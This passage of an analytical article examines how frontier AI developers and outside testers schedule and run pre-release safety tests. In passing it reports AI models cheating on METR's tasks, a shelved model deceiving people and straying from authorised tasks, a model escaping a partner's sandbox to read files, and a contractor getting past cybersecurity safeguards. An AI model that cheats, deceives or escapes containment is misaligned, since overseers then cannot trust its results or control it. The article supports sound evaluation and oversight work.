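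Outside testers can use a less accurate version of the method. When OpenAI tried it with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. That is accurate enough to detect a fault that has become ten times as common.

OpenAI now uses the method in its releases. Its GPT-5.6 system card from July includes forecasts of changes in disallowed content, and the simulation of Codex work on Astra described earlier is another example.

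### Retiring tests that have stopped being useful

Developers also drop old tests to make room for new ones. OpenAI retired two tests of whether models resist hidden instructions, one using connected apps and the other search and function calls, because recent models scored nearly perfectly. On a newer test of direct attempts to override its instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of the time, so that test will probably have to go soon too.

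OpenAI is more cautious about HealthBench. It believes leading models are approaching the point where noise hides any further improvement, and recommends the professional version for measuring progress. In its internal work, improvements on the professional version have been a much better guide to results on other tests. But OpenAI still reported the old versions for Astra, which continues the series of results but requires extra runs.

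A test can also lose its value while models still do badly on it. Anthropic plans to retire its test of how well models can evade DNA screening, on which Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. The grading may reject designs that would work and accept others that wouldn't produce a functioning virus. Anthropic is therefore increasingly unsure whether the scores are useful for judging real danger.

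If a developer drops a test because every model passes it, a later model could get worse without anyone noticing. The GPT-4o update showed that this can happen. A cheap automated test is worth keeping to catch such declines, even if its results no longer belong in a system card. OpenAI, for example, repeats jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing to check that new models still resist them. An expensive test that every model passes is harder to justify running on every release, but the developer could run it on every third or fourth.

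### Risk reports that cover all models

Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports also save work. Each one sets out the full argument for all of the company's models and safeguards, so the system card for a new release only has to explain what that model changes.

Combining the models in one report also makes it easier to update their risk assessments all at once. After disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in its August report. The cards for Mythos 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 then used the new rating.

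But such a report soon goes out of date. The August report covers Anthropic's models and actions as of 15 July. By 9 November the company had made six more releases, beginning with Opus 5. To understand the risk from the newest model, a reader has to read the report and then the changes in later cards. With an average of 23 days between releases and a report every six months, about eight releases come out between one report and the next.

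### Delaying a release

A developer can also slow its releases. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

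In this case the tests had already found the problem, so OpenAI needed the time mainly to produce a better model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new Astra than planned, depending on when in October the release would have been.

OpenAI still released another model in the family, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September, a day after the news about Astra. It advertises Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price. A fault serious enough to stop one model's release is a good reason to repeat the relevant tests on the other, though the two may have been trained quite differently.

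Anthropic announced a different kind of delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The wait presumably gives testers time to find problems before Anthropic uses the model to help build its successor.

A fourteen-day wait is a moderate delay for models of this class. Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 an average of 72 days apart, so the wait would take up about a fifth of the time between releases. Fourteen days is long enough for an outside assessment like the one METR did in ten business days with Mythos 5.1, or for a long series of agent tests. A fixed wait also removes some of the pressure to shorten tests, because researchers gain nothing if the testers finish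 early. It is less useful for finding problems that appear only after weeks of ordinary work.

Amodei also announced two longer delays. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. More testing alone wouldn't end either delay, because Anthropic also has to improve its models and safeguards.

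### Late, thin and missing system cards

A developer may finish its tests on time but publish the results late, so customers use the model before they can see the evidence about its safety. OpenAI launched its Deep Research agent in early February 2025 and published the system card about three weeks later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model that March, also about three weeks before publishing its model card. Critics complained that Google's card gave few details of tests for dangerous capabilities.

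In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI may still have run the tests, but outsiders couldn't check. The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 was about the same problem. By then, California's reporting law was in effect, which gives developers less freedom to publish late.

OpenAI now often adds to an existing card instead of publishing a new one. Of eight recent documents listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page in autumn 2026, three were addenda and a fourth was an October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. One addendum, attached to the Astra card, covered GPT-6.1 Terra, and another covered a version of Luna that OpenAI updated on 29 October without changing its name.

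A short addendum is reasonable if it makes clear which tests OpenAI repeated and which results it carried over. The appendix for Sol and Luna, for example, contained much more evidence than readers might expect from an appendix. OpenAI is also more open about updates that keep the same name than it was with GPT-4o in April 2025. In August 2026, it published a separate document for an update to GPT-5.6 and again reported safety results.

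Developers sometimes publish a card before they have finished testing. When OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6, it published a card and promised an updated version for the general release. An early card gives the first users some evidence, but anyone who cites it has to check which version they have.

Outsiders can judge whether a card was late only if they know when it first appeared. The Astra card has a publication date and a dated list of changes. Google DeepMind's list gives one date for each model, which may be the date of the latest update. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that date is 27 June 2025, more than two months after the first card came out, so the list no longer shows how long users waited for that first card.

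## Outside testers and the time they are given

Developers set the timetable for outside testers as well as for their own staff. A tester can start only when the developer shares a checkpoint, and must finish before the release for the results to affect it. Both dates can change at short notice.

Some of these testers are private organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio. The main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

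### From the agreement to the launch decision

An outside test starts with an agreement on what the tester will see, what it may publish and who pays. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its tests, though companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it free access and tokens. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, so METR warns readers not to rely on the test as formal oversight.

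The developer then gives the tester access to one or more checkpoints. For Sol, METR received the final checkpoint and a version it calls "railfree" (presumably one without safeguards), along with the model's unedited reasoning.

Next, the tester connects its tasks to the model and adjusts the scaffold. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for this. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks testers to run at least a baseline in Codex, because a simpler scaffold can understate what a model can do.

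After the runs, someone has to check whether the model solved the tasks without cheating. METR often reports a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 when reviewers stopped counting successes achieved by cheating. Sol cheated so often that its estimate depended mostly on how METR treated those attempts. It was 11.3 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 if it left them out and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. A tester with no time for human review might publish one of them without noticing the cheating.

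The developer decides what to do with outside testers' results. Anthropic writes in the Mythos 5.1 card that their input contributes to its risk assessments and launch decisions.

A late change can force the tester to repeat some of this work or leave it out:

| Step | If the checkpoint changes | If the release date moves forward |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Usually stands | Usually stands |
| Access | Tester needs access to the new checkpoint | Fewer days remain |
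| Setup | Tester rechecks prompts and tools | Tester drops tests that take long to build |
| Runs | Tester repeats those meant to describe the released model | Fewer tasks or attempts |
| Analysis | Tester reviews the new runs | Less human review |
| Use of the result | Developer waits for new results or carries over the old ones | Result may arrive after the decision |

Postponing a release gives the tester more time, but the developer may use that time to train the model further, which produces another checkpoint to test.

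The documents that outside testers review can also change. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then sent a revised version on 3 March, 26 days after the model's release, and METR had to write a second review.

### How much time testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported complaints from eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models. They had "just days" for tests that they said would normally take months. According to TechBriefly (2025), which summarised the report, testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some concerning capabilities only after two months.

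Testers now have more automated tests than they did for GPT-4, so they can probably do more in a week. But the example shows that a capability can take much longer to find than most current tests last.

Testers made similar complaints in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). Some said they had days instead of weeks for testing. Several organisations often share a single *endpoint*, the address to which their software sends requests, and its usage limits prevent them from running large tests in the time they have. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blames the voluntary nature of access. Testers "have to stay on their good side" because developers choose whether to give access, which makes it harder to insist on more time.

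Published testing periods allow a partial check on these accounts. miclchen collected many of them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with the help of an AI model, and spot-checked the results. The table combines that compilation's figures for 2026 with details from METR and the system cards. A dash marks a detail that these sources don't give.

| Tester | Model | Time | Version tested | Limits |
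|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 working days | – | – |
| CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | One week | – | – |
| Apollo Research | Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than 12 days | Two checkpoints | No formal assessment |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.5 | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | Biology only |
| METR | Claude Mythos 5 | – | – | Needed more time, tests and information |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version | No robust estimate, because of cheating |
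| METR | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days | – | Few tests of its own |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | – | Near-final version | Limited time, and the model often mentioned being tested |
| METR | Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 business days | – | Five tasks, no assessment of alignment |
| METR | Claude Mythos 5.2 | – | Early snapshot | Only some internal information |

Apollo received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo decided against a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop.

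The figures only partly support the claim that testing periods are getting shorter. UK AISI's time fell from eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to three working days with Opus 4.6. But METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, both shorter than the 10 business days it had in September 2026. Its work on GPT-5 took three weeks, which matches what the Future of Life Institute (2025) found, that the longest continuous access OpenAI had given an outside tester was between two and three weeks. Developers often don't disclose testing periods, so the known ones may not be typical.

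Tests also overlap. METR published its summary for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and its summary for Opus 5.5 on 22 September (METR, 2026). It dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September.

Hours worked are a better measure of effort than days of access, because a tester may use only a few of those days. Anthropic reports that one contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours trying to bypass Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. It obtained working exploits in four sessions, each time with the help of a weaker model. The successful methods needed a lot of manual work, so a determined attacker with several hundred hours might get further.

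Even with enough time, a tester may lack suitable tasks. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a hacking benchmark, built from serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Forty would cost $2 million to $4 million, and would lose much of their value as test material once they became public.

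### How a usage cap limits a test

The time needed for the runs is at least

days = (tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt) / tokens allowed per day

Suppose a tester has 40 hacking tasks and wants five attempts at each. The developer allows one million tokens per minute through the endpoint, or 1.44 billion per day. The limit is invented, but UK AISI has used both budgets per attempt.

| Tokens per attempt | Total tokens | One tester | Four testers sharing equally |
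|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2 billion | 1.4 days | 5.6 days |
| 100 million | 20 billion | 13.9 days | 55.6 days |

Ten business days are usually 14 calendar days. A tester with sole use of the endpoint could barely finish the larger test in that time by running it day and night from the first minute, which would leave no time for setup or analysis. With a quarter of the capacity, the tester could complete only 50 of the 200 attempts. If a new checkpoint replaced the old one halfway through, only 25 of those 50 attempts would be on the model that the developer meant to release.

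Testing with a smaller token budget can make a model look weaker than it is. In UK AISI's tests on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. OpenAI recommends that testers report a result as a lower bound if they stop while scores are still rising.

Real limits can be looser or tighter than the example, and a developer may choose not to count repeated input in full. Testers should therefore ask how the limit works before choosing their tasks. For a developer with spare computing capacity, raising the limit is one of the cheapest ways to improve a short test.

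### METR's part in the Mythos 5.1 card

METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 is section 2.3.6 of the system card, and METR also published it separately. The two accounts are not independent, because METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR explains this at the top of its own page and adds that the agreement was unpaid. Anthropic introduces the section as findings that METR shared with it, so people who read only the card wouldn't learn from that section that Anthropic could edit the text.

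METR's own tests were an open-ended research task called Sunlight, a set of conceptual arguments, and a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Mythos 5.1 was markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 on the speedrun, though METR thinks Anthropic may have trained the models on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 was below expert level on the other two, which require more judgement. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

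In the executive summary, Anthropic cites METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment that the risk from automated AI research is low. That is fair to METR's overall conclusion, but METR states in a footnote that it did not set out to check whether the model stayed within any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR also considered the speedrun result consistent with an above-trend increase in some abilities relevant to AI research, whereas Anthropic describes the model's effect on its research as in line with current trends.

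METR also relied on a source that it couldn't disclose, which made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Readers can't judge how much of the conclusion depends on that source. They also can't tell from the section which snapshot METR tested, since Anthropic gives outside testers different versions. METR had access ten business days before the 1 September release, so its access began by about 18 August.

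### Why developers limit access

Security is one reason to limit access. An unreleased model may have dangerous abilities and no finished safeguards, and each additional tester gives thieves another organisation to target. A tester's systems may also be too weak to contain the model. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in a partner's sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but OpenAI's models had compromised Hugging Face during a test only weeks earlier.

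Developers also want to protect information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic writes that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. These are good reasons to restrict what testers may see and publish, but weaker reasons to give them three days instead of ten with the same API.

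Late changes to the model better explain why tests are short. A developer that keeps improving a model until shortly before release has no final checkpoint to share until then. It can either freeze the model and wait while outsiders test it, or give them an earlier version. A four-week freeze is hard for a company that releases a model about every three weeks. Anthropic gave UK AISI access to an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before release, and described this as "fairly short notice".

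### Earlier and standing access

Access during training would give testers more time. If a tester has ten days with the release candidate and setup takes four, doing the setup on an early checkpoint would leave all ten for runs and analysis. OpenAI made this possible for GPT-5 by giving outside testers both early checkpoints and final candidates. Access during training would also help with harm that occurs before release, which is Hobbhahn's main reason for wanting it.

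The drawback of testing an early checkpoint is that some tests need repeating, because the results may not hold for the final one. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 were 47 days old when Anthropic released the model. METR had described an early snapshot as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. The 47 days gave Anthropic plenty of time to respond, but a quick rerun on the final checkpoint would have shown whether the description still held.

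Under standing access, a tester keeps its access from one release to the next. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. The arrangement avoids the need to negotiate and set up access for each model, and lets testers see internal evidence that they couldn't get from running tasks.

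METR's reviews suggest how much this evidence matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of one report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. For the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also had extensive private data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

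METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also drew on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could not have made that estimate with more days of API access alone, because the estimate concerns the company's progress rather than one model's abilities.

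Readers have to take more of such an assessment on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Standing access also makes a tester more dependent on one developer's goodwill. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess, but a tester that can lose its access still has a reason to avoid conflict with the developer.

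### Assessing a developer periodically

An outside tester can assess a developer at fixed intervals instead of testing every model before release. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The assessment covered agents used inside the companies, so it could include models that testing tied to public releases would miss.

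METR published the report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and published the system card for Mythos Preview. A periodic assessment is therefore a poor way to decide whether a new model is safe to release, but it can shorten the test of that model. METR used the report as background for its assessments of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

METR had reused earlier work in a similar way in November 2025, when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two weeks. It had already concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose serious risks from automated AI research or from a model escaping and copying itself. METR then had to establish that the new model was such an improvement. It looked for important changes in the model's design, training incentives and opportunities to act, and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which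 was on trend. Reusing the earlier conclusion saves a lot of work, as long as each new model is only a small improvement.

### Testing after release and sharing results

A tester doesn't need permission to test a model already on sale. The two researchers who criticised the GPT-5.4 Pro release proposed a small team to do this quickly for each important release. METR has tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's evidence from tests of public models.

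The three agent tests priced earlier together cost $9,754 per full pass. Anthropic, OpenAI or Google puts out a new release about every nine days, so an outside team that ran the tests on each one would spend about $400,000 a year, plus salaries. The team would test exactly what customers get and could publish the results freely.

An outside team that tested only after release would learn less about dangerous capabilities, because it couldn't switch off the safeguards. A hacking test of Fable 5.1, for example, would mostly measure Opus 4.8, which answers the requests that the safeguards block. Any problem the team found would already have reached users. Quick tests after release therefore work best for checking published scores and for testing products that developers leave untested, such as a Pro mode.

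Outside testers could save money by reusing each other's results. Hugging Face describes how a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for overlapping tests, then publish only a score. If all four ran PaperBench at $9,500 each, they would spend $38,000. If the first group shared its full records, the other three could spend their combined $28,500 on new tests. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, provides a common format for detailed results and software that converts records from several popular testing tools.

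Groups can reuse each other's test results only if they need them for the same model version and settings. To check a developer's score independently, an auditor has to rerun at least part of the test. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent testers from sharing results before release, when they have the least time.

### Minimum testing times

Appendix 3.4 of the EU's Code of Practice, as quoted by miclchen, describes a testing period of "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, describes the same length as often necessary for substantially novel systems. The longest period stated in the table for 2026 is half that.

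The Code's wording is guidance on what is usually appropriate, which leaves room for shorter tests. The quoted sentence also doesn't mention outside testers, so a developer might argue that 20 days of work by its own staff are enough.

A strict minimum of 20 business days per test would be a heavy load for testers at the current pace of releases. That is four weeks, longer than the average of 23 days between Anthropic's releases. A tester that covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have about three tests running at any time. Limiting the requirement to substantially new models, as the wording of AEF-1 suggests, would reduce the load, but somebody would have to decide which models qualify.

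The rule would also have to specify what happens when the checkpoint changes. If a new checkpoint restarts the testing period, a small late fix could delay a release by four weeks, and a developer might leave a known fault in place to avoid the delay. If it doesn't, a developer could satisfy the rule with an early version that differs a lot from the released one. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint exactly four weeks before the release on 7 August 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. That would meet a 20-day rule only if time with the early checkpoint counted. A reasonable compromise would be to count that time but require testers to repeat a short set of tests on the release candidate.

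Governments are also doing more testing. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes a US plan, announced in 2026, to test leading models for national security risks before release. If government testers share an endpoint with everyone else, their work could leave other testers with even less capacity.

More time helps only if testers know what to test and how to measure it. UK AISI presents its published thoughts on which systems to test, and when, as the start of a discussion rather than as firm recommendations. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is ahead of the science because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. METR had a similar problem when measuring Sol's capability. Another two weeks would have produced more runs, but METR would still have had to decide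 how to count the ones in which the model cheated.
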